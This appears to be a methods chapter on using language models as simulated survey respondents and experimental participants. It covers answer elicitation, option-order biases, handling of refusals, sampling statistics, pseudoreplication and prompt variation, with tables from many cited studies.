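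Researchers who aim to predict people's responses can choose the presentation by accuracy and cost, even if it differs from the procedure people followed, as long as the final test uses separate human data. The battery is a sensible starting point because it is the cheapest. The measure of accuracy should fit the purpose of the forecast. Forecasting how opinion is spread across a group requires a close match between distributions, while forecasting the responses of particular people requires low individual error.

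## How the answer is asked for

After deciding which questions share a conversation, a researcher has to choose how the model should answer them. A tick on a paper form needs little interpretation, but a model produces text, which the researcher can turn into data in several ways.

### Sampling, reading probabilities and classifying replies

Suppose a survey asks how someone voted in the 2016 US election, and the options are Clinton, Trump and did not vote. A researcher can get the model's answer in three ways:

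- Sample an answer. The prompt asks for one of the options and nothing else, and the software records what the model writes.
- Read the token probabilities. The software looks up how likely the model is to begin its answer with each option, so a single call gives a figure for all three.
- Classify a free reply. The model answers in its own words, and then a person, a set of rules or a second call to a model matches the reply to an option.

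Reading a model's answer probabilities and sampling its answers can give different results for the same question. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Clinton" with probability 0.03 and with "Trump" with probability 0.01, and almost all the rest goes to the opening words of a refusal. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 75 per cent for Clinton, whereas 100 samples would contain about 96 refusals. Researchers can detect the problem by checking the total probability of the permitted answers, which Aher and colleagues called *Z* and which is only 0.04 here.

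*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting answers from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. The models predicted how individual Americans and Germans had answered four political surveys. Each prompt came in four versions, with the options as full text or as letters, in the original order or reversed. The table shows how closely a model's answers agreed across these versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

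| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only the options permitted | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the token after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Sampled answer, with only the options permitted | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| The same, after written reasoning | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free reply, which the same model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

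Sampled answers were also more accurate than first-token probabilities at predicting how each person had voted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain was more than 0.2 for the German surveys and 0.15 for the American election survey. There was no clear difference for the fourth survey, which was about social change.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities altogether, but their results for groups are more mixed. On the American election survey, no other method came significantly closer than first-token probabilities to the real distribution of votes within groups. That comparison probably makes token probabilities look better than they are, because it leaves out every setting with more than 10 per cent invalid answers, and token probabilities produced many of those.

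### A free number or a list of options

In the study with the 25 budget choices, Wang and colleagues also had four models make five decisions in economic games. In one version the models could name any whole number in the permitted range, and in the other they chose from 21 listed amounts. Listing the amounts significantly changed the average decision in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

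Some of these changes may come from the gaps between the amounts on the list. In most games the list went up in steps of 5. It included every whole number only in the public goods game, where players contribute up to 20 units to a common pool. When GPT-4o had to name the smallest offer it would accept from another player, it said $1 in all 100 runs, and $1 was not on the list.

A list also made the smaller models' budget choices less consistent. On the risk version, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.953 to 0.853, below the range of average scores in human experiments, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 0.980 to 0.902. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's scores did not change significantly.

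Wang and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended answers wherever possible, while Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying restricted answers first. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases the model should get the options that people had. An "open-ended" answer in the budget study was still a pair of numbers in a fixed format, and the point was to avoid adding a list that the task did not need. In the political surveys, people had chosen from a list.

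### The order of the options

The most striking result on option order comes from an early model, GPT-3.5, and is now of historical interest. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. One study asked for the respondent's political orientation on a seven-point scale that ended with "strongly conservative". GPT-3.5 chose that option in 1,026 of 1,030 runs (99.6 per cent). When the researchers reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now the last option, in 1,023 of 1,030 runs (99.3 per cent). Among the people in Many Labs 2, 38 per cent were liberal, 39 per cent moderate and 23 per cent conservative.

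In the same runs, GPT-3.5 also rated how much five moral concerns, such as fairness and respect for authority, matter in judging right and wrong. Its average ratings hardly depended on whether it had called itself liberal or conservative, differing by less than 0.2 points on every concern. Human liberals and conservatives in an earlier study differed by up to 1.4 points. A claim about GPT-3.5's moral ratings would therefore have been much more reliable than a claim about its political identity, which was an artefact of the prompt.

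Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options for nine questions that GPT-3.5 had answered the same way in almost every run, and six of the answers stayed the same. For example, in over 99 per cent of runs, the model still said that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. But when asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect, it switched from "a lot of praise" in 99 per cent of runs to "no praise" in 96 per cent. The order of the options can therefore determine an answer even when the model gives it in almost every run.

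In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) looked for the same problem in nine models from 2024 or earlier. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and asked each version 25 times. All nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first.

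Kreutner and colleagues report the share of questions on which each model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution after a change to the options.

| Model | Order reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option removed or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 48% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 3% |

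The measure gives low scores to models whose answers vary anyway, because two batches of 25 samples from the same prompt would rarely match exactly. The low figures for the smallest models therefore mix the effect of the change with ordinary variation. The differences within a row are more informative. For most of the nine models, reversing the order lowered the figure more than removing "don't know" did.

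The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues is somewhat newer, since it includes Qwen3 models from 2025. When larger models sampled an answer from the permitted options, agreement across orders and labels was fairly good, at 0.74. We can't predict from the older results how strongly a 2026 model favours the last option, but the test is easy to repeat on any model.

A common remedy is to use each order in half of the sessions and average the results. With GPT-3.5, this would have produced a sample that was half strongly liberal and half strongly conservative, like a polarised public, with a mean close to "moderate". Neither the split nor the mean describes the model, so researchers should report the results for each order separately before combining them.

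The labels and layout of the options can matter too. Swapping the letters A and B changed the answers of the small Qwen model in Kang's study. Schelb and colleagues got better results with the options on a single line, separated by commas, than with one option per line.

### Middle options and "don't know"

A scale with an even number of points has no middle option, so the respondent has to lean one way. Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to even scales and removed it from odd ones. With a middle option, the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B moved towards the centre on scales of every length. The smaller models were less consistent, although all nine models moved towards the centre when a four-point scale became a five-point one.

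They also report that eight of the nine models chose the middle of an 11-point scale significantly more often than random choice would predict. This is weaker evidence of a bias than the shift between two versions of one question, because a respondent with moderate views would also choose the middle. The shift is harder to explain that way, since both versions ask the same thing.

A "don't know" option lets the model decline without breaking the format. When the researchers removed it, the larger models' answers barely changed, but those of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B tended slightly towards the centre of the scale. If people could answer "don't know", the model should have that option too, and researchers should treat those answers the same way for both. Otherwise they may compare people who had an opinion with a model that had to give one.

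### Reasoning and structured output

Researchers can get a model to answer in a fixed format by asking for it in the prompt or by using software that blocks every token that does not fit. If the prompt only asks, the model may still write something else. Blocking guarantees a usable answer but hides refusals, because a model that would have declined must choose an option.

A JSON template can ask for a reason as well as an answer. A model generates text in order, so the reason can change the answer only if the template puts it first; otherwise it can only justify an answer already given.

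Ahnert and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on surveys with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning did not consistently bring the answers closer to those of real groups of voters, and on some surveys it made them worse. A model cannot work out how someone voted if the description leaves out what decided their vote. Reasoning helped a great deal in the flanker test, where the model only has to work out which letter is in the middle.

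Reasoning also complicates the use of token probabilities. The software reads them after the reasoning has ended, when the text may already have settled the answer. A probability of 0.99 at that point applies only to that line of reasoning, and another sample might have led to a different option.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

How to ask for an answer was central to an exchange in the journal *PNAS* about whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3). They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The models replied freely, and the researchers coded the replies as yes or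 no.

Dentella and colleagues found that the models were right only 56 to 59 per cent of the time. The models said yes in 75 per cent of replies, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The 80 human participants did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences but far better on the ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models were insensitive to violations of grammar and biased towards answering yes.

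Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question adds a task demand, because it tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows the grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. They also noticed that people and models had been given slightly different instructions. Both saw the same question, but people were also told to press C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. So they ran the models again with an instruction to respond with C or N.

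In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that people had judged single sentences, not pairs. They reanalysed the probabilities, looking for a cut-off that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dentella and colleagues | A question about one sentence, with a free reply | 56–59% correct |
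| Hu and colleagues, pairs | Two similar sentences and no question | At or near 100%, except on sentences with several nested clauses |
| Hu and colleagues, rerun | A question about one sentence, to answer with C or N | davinci2 and davinci3 near chance; GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 better than people |
| Leivada and colleagues | One sentence and no question | 58–60% correct with the best cut-off |

The cut-off test is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because sentence length affects the result. The test uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*). A sentence's total surprisal is the sum over its words, so it grows with length. If each word of a grammatical 20-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the total is 20 × 2.3 = 46. If each word of an ungrammatical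 six-word sentence has a probability of 0.02, the total is 6 × 3.9 = 23. A cut-off between these totals would accept the ungrammatical sentence and reject the grammatical one, even if the model preferred the grammatical version in every pair. The pairs are good evidence that the models had picked up the grammatical differences, contrary to the claim that they were insensitive to violations.

Leivada and colleagues are right that people were not asked to choose between two sentences. The rerun with C and N comes closest to the human task. In it, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2, so in davinci3 the bias was an artefact of the free reply. Both GPT-3 models still performed near chance, so the free reply does not explain their poor judgements. The success of GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to interpret because it may not be the same version as the ChatGPT of February 2023,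 and so the prompt may not be the only thing that changed.

The rerun still tested people and models differently in some ways. Each person saw only one type of sentence, and the researchers had excluded 14 people who failed simple attention checks. The answer key was also open to dispute. It counted sentences of the same type as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted them in 43 per cent of judgements.

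In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 120 people rate seven difficult sentences. The average ratings contradicted the answer key, a classification by linguists, on six of them. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings. When told to answer as an expert in the school of linguistics behind the key, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each agreed with the key on five sentences. Seven sentences are very few, but matching the key clearly required a different prompt from matching people's ratings.

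### Mistakes in classifying free replies

The two sides of the *PNAS* exchange also disagreed about how to code answers. In the rerun, one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted the final "C" as a correct answer. Leivada and colleagues objected that nobody would accept this answer from a person.

Rakshit and colleagues measured coding errors on a larger scale, using 840 free replies that an earlier study led by Dentella had coded as right or wrong. The replies were models' answers to short puzzles, such as who had hugged whom. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants judge the replies, and counted a reply as miscoded if at least 80 per cent of its judges disagreed with the original code. By this standard, 191 replies coded as wrong were right and 54 coded as right were wrong. Correcting these errors would raise the models' accuracy by 16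 percentage points. For over a third of the replies, the judges did not reach 80 per cent agreement either way.

Some of these were simple mistakes, but others show why free replies are hard to code. In one puzzle, Molly saw Mary hugging John, and the question was whether Molly hugged John. The model replied that there was not enough information to tell. The answer in the key was "no", so the original coders marked the reply wrong, though many readers would call it the better answer.

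Token probabilities can also do well on the same puzzles. Llama 2 70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every puzzle, although it had made errors in its written replies. Newer models do well when they simply answer. GPT-5 scored higher than people, who got 85 per cent right when they could reread the text.

Automatic coding of replies needs checking too. Rupprecht and colleagues tested several ways of extracting the chosen option against answers they had labelled by hand. Three language models got between 77 and 97.5 per cent right, while a carefully written text-matching rule got all of them right. Schelb and colleagues also found that simple matching worked better than a trained classifier. Both studies asked for one of a few listed options, so the result may not hold for longer replies.

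### Refusals and invalid answers

An answer can be invalid because the model refuses, ignores the format, or breaks a rule of the task, for example by dividing 100 points into shares that add up to 110. Researchers usually discard such answers and keep sampling until they have enough valid ones, so the data set looks complete. Of 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many answers were invalid.

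Discarding invalid answers is harmless if they are equally common everywhere, but they rarely are. In the World Values Survey test, an average of 96 per cent of answers were valid, but on questions about how elections are run, Qwen2.5 7B refused, chose "don't know" or gave an invalid answer 91 per cent of the time. Telling models not to refuse did not reliably help. When Rupprecht and colleagues added the sentence "You better do not refuse the answer", Qwen2.5 7B and Yi-1.5 6B refused more often on most topics.

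A model's refusals can create a difference between its ratings and people's. Suppose researchers ask participants to rate how acceptable two actions are, one of them violent, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ask the model to rate each action 100 times, and it refuses to rate the violent one in 80 of those runs.

| Action | Mean of the people | Valid answers from the model | Mean of the model's valid answers |
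|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Hitting an intruder | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| All ratings pooled | 50 | 120 | 63 |

The model's pooled mean is (100 × 70 + 20 × 30) / 120 = 63, so it seems 13 points more tolerant than people, although its valid answers match theirs exactly on both actions. The gap appears because the refusals removed most of the low ratings. Averaging within each action first, and then across actions, brings the model's mean back to 50.

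That correction assumes the 80 missing ratings would have resembled the 20 valid ones. The model's mean rating for hitting an intruder would be 6 if all 80 had been 0, and 86 if all had been 100. With so many refusals, the valid answers alone cannot show whether the model agrees with people about this action.

How to treat a refusal depends on the aim of the study. A study that describes the model should report the refusal rate for each item alongside the ratings. If the aim is to predict what people will say, a refusal is a wrong prediction, because the people did answer. Ahnert and colleagues did this when they predicted individual votes, counting every invalid answer as wrong.

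## What repeated samples of one item measure

Each answer from a model is a sample, so a researcher who asks a question only once may record an unlikely answer. Asking the same question many times, in a new session with the same prompt, shows how often the model gives each answer. For example, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) used 30 separate requests for each combination of prompt, dataset and model. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

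Repeated samples from one prompt describe the model's answers under that prompt, however many a researcher draws. They don't show how much the model's average answer would change under another fair prompt, or how much people differ from one another. Researchers can express the variation in each case as a standard deviation on the same scale, so the three are easy to confuse.

### The error of a model's mean

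Suppose a researcher writes *P* equivalent prompts and draws *N* samples with each. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the model's mean answer from prompt to prompt, and σₛ the standard deviation of its samples under a single prompt. The standard error of the overall mean is

SE = √(σₚ² / *P* + σₛ² / (*P* × *N*))

Extra samples shrink the second term, but shrinking the first requires more prompts. The table uses standard deviations of 0.4 for prompts and 0.5 for samples, which would be plausible for ratings on a five-point scale.

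| Prompts | Samples with each | Total samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.06 |

A researcher who draws 100 samples from one prompt would normally report a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. That is correct for a claim about this exact prompt. For a claim about how the model answers the question in general, the error is about 0.4, eight times as large, because the mean under any one prompt typically lies about that far from the average over all prompts.

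Survey statisticians describe the same loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the share of total variance that lies between groups. In the example, ρ = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25) = 0.39. With 100 samples from one prompt, the design effect is about 40, so the samples carry as much information as 2.5 answers, each from a different prompt. Ten samples from each of ten prompts carry as much information as about 22 such answers.

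One prompt gives no information about σₚ. With several prompts, the standard error of the model's overall mean is the standard deviation of its means under each prompt, divided by √*P*. This includes both sources of error. After a certain point, more samples per prompt reduce the error only slightly. In the example, going from 10 to 100 samples with each of ten prompts lowers it only from 0.136 to 0.127.

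The formula treats the prompts as interchangeable examples from a larger set. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), this requires prompts that measure the same thing and keep the task, content and answer format constant. Models and temperatures are not interchangeable in this way. More samples at a temperature of 1 don't show how a model responds at 0.5, so researchers should report results for each model and temperature separately.

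Most experiments also have several items, which are a sample of the questions the researcher could have asked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance into variance between questions and variance between samples of the same question. Taking more samples per question reduces only the variance between samples. Wu and colleagues saw this in CogGym when they increased the runs of Gemma 4 26B from 5 to 50. Its *R*² on text experiments stayed at 0.48 or 0.49, and the confidence interval hardly narrowed.

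### A hundred samples and a hundred participants

A hundred participants each have their own opinions and experiences, and the standard error of their mean indicates how well they represent a larger population, whereas a hundred samples from a model all come from one trained network. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from that network's distribution, but not that they are independent in the way that different people's answers are. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with the word "only". Run-to-run differences in such a model are noise around one fixed judgement, while differences between people reflect how they interpret a sentence.

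In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) separates the unit of observation (a single response) from the unit of analysis (the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion). The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| How this model answers with this exact prompt | Sessions |
| How this model answers the question under any fair prompt | Prompts |
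| Whether this model differs from people on questions of this type | Items |
| How language models in general answer | Models |

Counting responses as if they were participants is called pseudoreplication. Lin warns that it can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. Treating every row of data as independent would have multiplied the effective sample size by more than 100 for one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

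The simplest remedy is to average before testing. A researcher with 40 items can reduce the model's samples to one mean per item, subtract the human mean for the same item, and test the 40 differences. The sample size is then 40, whether the model answered each item ten times or a thousand. Lin recommends this kind of pairing because it removes differences in difficulty between items. If the researcher also wants to measure variation between sessions, a multilevel model can estimate it alongside the variation between items.

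Claims about language models in general are the hardest to support, because few studies test enough models. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as describing only those models. *GYROval* reports that even with 11 to 20 models, the usual corrections leave a test with a false positive rate of 8 to 12 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

For studies that use a model in place of participants, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a different count, the number of real people the model effectively represents. As a simplified example, suppose a model's answers miss the true level of support for a policy by 10 percentage points. A survey of 25 people typically misses by about the same amount when opinion is evenly split, since √(0.25 / 25) = 0.1. The model is therefore worth about 25 respondents on this question, and drawing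 10,000 samples from it would not raise that number.

### Nearly identical answers and significance tests

Park and colleagues ran 14 studies on GPT-3.5. In six of them, the model gave the same answer in at least 99 per cent of runs to a question that the analysis depended on. For example, it chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs. The answers varied too little to analyse, so the researchers had to abandon the planned tests.

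A small amount of variation is more misleading than none, because the software then produces a result. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. In a study of how generous different gifts seem, *d* was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. A value that large could come from a bigger difference between the conditions, a narrower spread, or both.

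In an invented example of how far spread alone can distort the comparison, people and a model each give 100 ratings per condition on a seven-point scale.

| | Mean in condition A | Mean in condition B | Standard deviation | *d* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Model | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 14.1 |

The model's effect is a fifth the size of the human effect, but its *d* is almost five times as large and its *t* statistic looks like overwhelming evidence. The test shows only that the model's two means differ under this prompt. Reporting the effect in scale points (0.1 against 0.5) avoids the distortion, and repeating the experiment with other prompts shows whether the 0.1-point effect is stable.

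Unanimous samples also leave some uncertainty. In Wang and colleagues' economic games, GPT-4o gave another player $50 out of $100 in all 100 runs. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the model could still give a different answer in up to 3 per cent of runs. This limit applies only to the prompt they used.

### How narrow the spread is

Wang and colleagues compared spread across those games by dividing the standard deviation of each decision by the range of permitted answers and averaging the results over five decisions. Each model ran at its default temperature.

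| | Normalised standard deviation | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.231 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 0.3 |

Temperature does not explain the ranking, since GPT-4o had the highest setting but only a quarter of Llama's spread. Llama's human-like spread also does not mean that it gave human-like answers. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one decision from a model and one from a person, and checked which was more likely under the human distribution. Llama failed this test in two of the games, while GPT-4o passed in all of them. But a model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose a comparison, so passing the test is not evidence that a model reproduces the variety in people's answers.

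Because models' answers vary less than people's, they are also a poor guide to how many participants a study needs, and Lin warns against using them this way. The required number grows with the square of the standard deviation. Someone who planned a human study of these games using GPT-4o's standard deviation instead of the human one would recruit about an eighteenth of the people needed.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models show the same pattern, but to very different degrees. Wu and colleagues compared the variation between repeated runs with the variation between people on the same items. GPT-5.2 showed 72 per cent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent, Gemma 4 14 per cent and Claude Opus 10 per cent. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models trained to follow instructions varied less than people over 200 samples of each vignette. Base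 models, which are trained only to continue text, varied more, but many of their answers were invalid.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the problem using targets with known answers. They asked GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it returned A in all 200 calls. On some of their targets, the raw scores of the two most likely answers differed by more than 14. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, a gap of 14 makes the top answer exp(14 / 2), or about 1,100, times as likely as the next. With that gap, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

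The title of that paper is too strong for some newer models. On the same 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its more frequent answer 77 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 did worse when asked to pick evenly among five numbers: it chose the same number in 46 per cent of calls.

Jang and colleagues link the narrowing to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version from each training stage, the average distance from the target distributions rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final one. Extra training on code did not have this effect in a Qwen model. Instruction training may narrow the answers because rewarding the single best answer teaches a model to repeat it.

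Some narrowing also comes from the prediction task itself. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models predicted individual survey answers from limited information, and their predictions had between 67 and 85 per cent of the human variance. Predictions from a random forest, a standard statistical method that uses no language model, had 72 per cent. Any method given little information about a person tends to predict an answer near the average. This helps explain why predictions about described individuals are narrow, but not why a model answering as itself gives the same reply a hundred times.

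### Temperature, personas and stated distributions

Researchers have tried to widen the spread of a model's answers by raising the temperature, by giving the model a different persona (a description of a person to imitate) in each session, or by asking it how a population would answer. The results of these three methods correspond to different human quantities.

| Method | What changes between answers | Human quantity it can approximate |
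|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Only the random draw | At best, how much one person's answer varies when asked again |
| Personas | The description of the respondent | Differences between the kinds of people described |
| Stated distribution | Nothing, since one reply gives the share for every answer | The spread of answers in a population |

Changing the temperature is the weakest of these ways to vary a model's answers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, ratings hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), raising the temperature often made models produce endless strings of random tokens before their answers became as varied as people's. Combining answers from several models brought the distribution closer to the human one but did not match it. For studies that describe a model,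 Wang and colleagues recommend the default temperature, which at least shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (2023), Lam, Zeng and colleagues made an early comparison of temperature with personas. They tested how GPT-3.5 interprets sentences such as "Ada talked with Eva. She…", where "she" could be either woman. Each simulated participant in one set had a random temperature between 0.2 and 1, while those in another set had personas with a title, a name and an English-speaking country.

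| Experiment | Variance: people | Variance: varied temperature | Variance: varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 2a | 0.034 | 0.043 | Not tested |
| 2b | 0.020 | 0.008 | Not tested |

With the same range of temperatures, people varied significantly more than the model in experiments 1 and 2b, but not in 2a. Roughly matching human variation in one experiment therefore doesn't justify using that range in another. The personas did no better than temperature, which is unsurprising, because knowing that someone is called Mr Smith and lives in England is almost no help in predicting how they read a pronoun.

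Personas are more useful when the description is relevant to the answer, as party membership is to a political question. But people who share a description still disagree. The variance in a population is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them, and a model that gives each persona one fixed answer omits the variance within groups. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 20 opinion questions, each with five personas, and repeated every combination 50 times. In 57 per cent of combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

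Adding personas or making them more detailed only partly solves this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, simulated survey respondents with 11 models. The distance between the simulated and real distributions fell as they added simulated respondents, but it levelled off at around 50 to 100 respondents and never approached zero. Larger samples of real answers kept getting closer to the full human distribution.

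Longer profiles usually helped, with diminishing returns, but in 26 per cent of the steps compared, accuracy for individuals and the match with the population moved in opposite directions. On a question about the effects of immigration, for example, a fuller profile made one Qwen3 model more accurate about individuals but raised its share of "quite good" answers from 35 to 44 per cent, further from the real share of 31 per cent.

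Asking a model directly for a population's distribution of answers works better than sampling individual answers. Jang and colleagues measured error with the total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to change to make two distributions match. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, the error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 personas and 0.22 when it stated the distribution in a single reply. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their average error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for personas.

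Wu and colleagues found the same advantage in experiments with images and videos. When Gemini 3.1 Pro stated the distribution instead of answering repeatedly, its median error fell from 0.29 to 0.14 for images and from 0.34 to 0.23 for videos.

A stated distribution covers only one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether the people who favour one policy also favour another. There is also no way to know how accurate the distribution is for a population that nobody has surveyed.

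For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This lowered GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36, whereas random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The method turns prompt sensitivity into differences between simulated people, which can mislead, as with GPT-3.5's political identity. For GPT-4o, the added variation was partly realistic, because the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas moved closer to the real ones and the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The method may therefore be useful for prediction, once a researcher has checked it against human data. But in a study that describes a model, it would present the effects of the prompt as differences of opinion.

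### Comparing means or whole distributions

Means are enough when the claim is about an average or the difference between two conditions, but they can mislead when people are divided. Suppose half of the participants answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answer 5. The table compares three models with these participants, using the gap in means, the Wasserstein distance (the average distance between answers of the same rank) and the total variation distance.

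| Model's answers | Gap in means | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 5 equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always answers 3 matches the human mean exactly but gives the same answer as none of the participants, while the model that always answers 5 is far from the mean but matches half of them. Total variation distance suits options with no natural order, such as political parties. On a rating scale, Wasserstein distance is usually better because it counts a 4 as closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

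A study that describes a model should normally make its main comparison between means, and show the human distribution alongside so readers can see whether the model's usual answer is common among people. Comparing the spread of one model's samples with the spread of a population's answers would be comparing random noise with differences of opinion. A study that forecasts how divided people are, how large a minority is, or how many people would choose an extreme option should try to match the whole human distribution.

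Comparing distributions takes more human data than comparing means, because small samples differ from one another by chance. On text experiments, Wu and colleagues found an average distance of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, between one half of their participants and the other. The best models' score of 0.10 is therefore closer to the achievable minimum than it looks. Splitting people into groups makes these chance differences larger. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates only about 100 respondents per question but addresses this problem by estimating the human distributions from the full survey datasets.

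## How far results move when the prompt is varied

To find out how much a result depends on its prompt, a researcher has to repeat the experiment with other defensible prompts. The apparent size of the effect will depend on which prompts they include and whether they compare single answers, averages or conclusions.

### Building a set of prompts

A prompt belongs in the set if it is defensible and gives the model the same facts, task and answer options as the original. In most experiments, researchers can choose the wording, layout, role sentence and amount of background. The table gives two versions of each for the invented experiment about a driver's blame.

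| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | How much is the driver to blame? | How much blame does the driver deserve? | "To blame" can also mean "the cause" |
| Layout | Story and question in one paragraph | Question on its own line | None |
| Role sentence | You are a participant in a study. | (None) | People knew they were in a study |
| Background | The story | The story and a sentence about the purpose of the study | Only one version matches what people read |

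Combining these options in every way gives 16 prompts. Changing one feature at a time takes only five, but it misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a layout that affects the answer only when there is no role sentence.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski turned instructions for human coders into prompts. They first varied how much of the information the prompt contained, and then its formatting, framing and wording. It helps to keep these stages apart because, when a prompt leaves out information, a different result may be a sensible response to a different task.

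*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared seven kinds of change to a prompt, including synonyms, paraphrases, typing errors and stray spaces. Some changes, such as typing errors, do not belong among the variations used to measure how far an experiment's results move. Typing errors are a good test of how a model copes with mistakes, but no careful researcher would choose a prompt that contains them.

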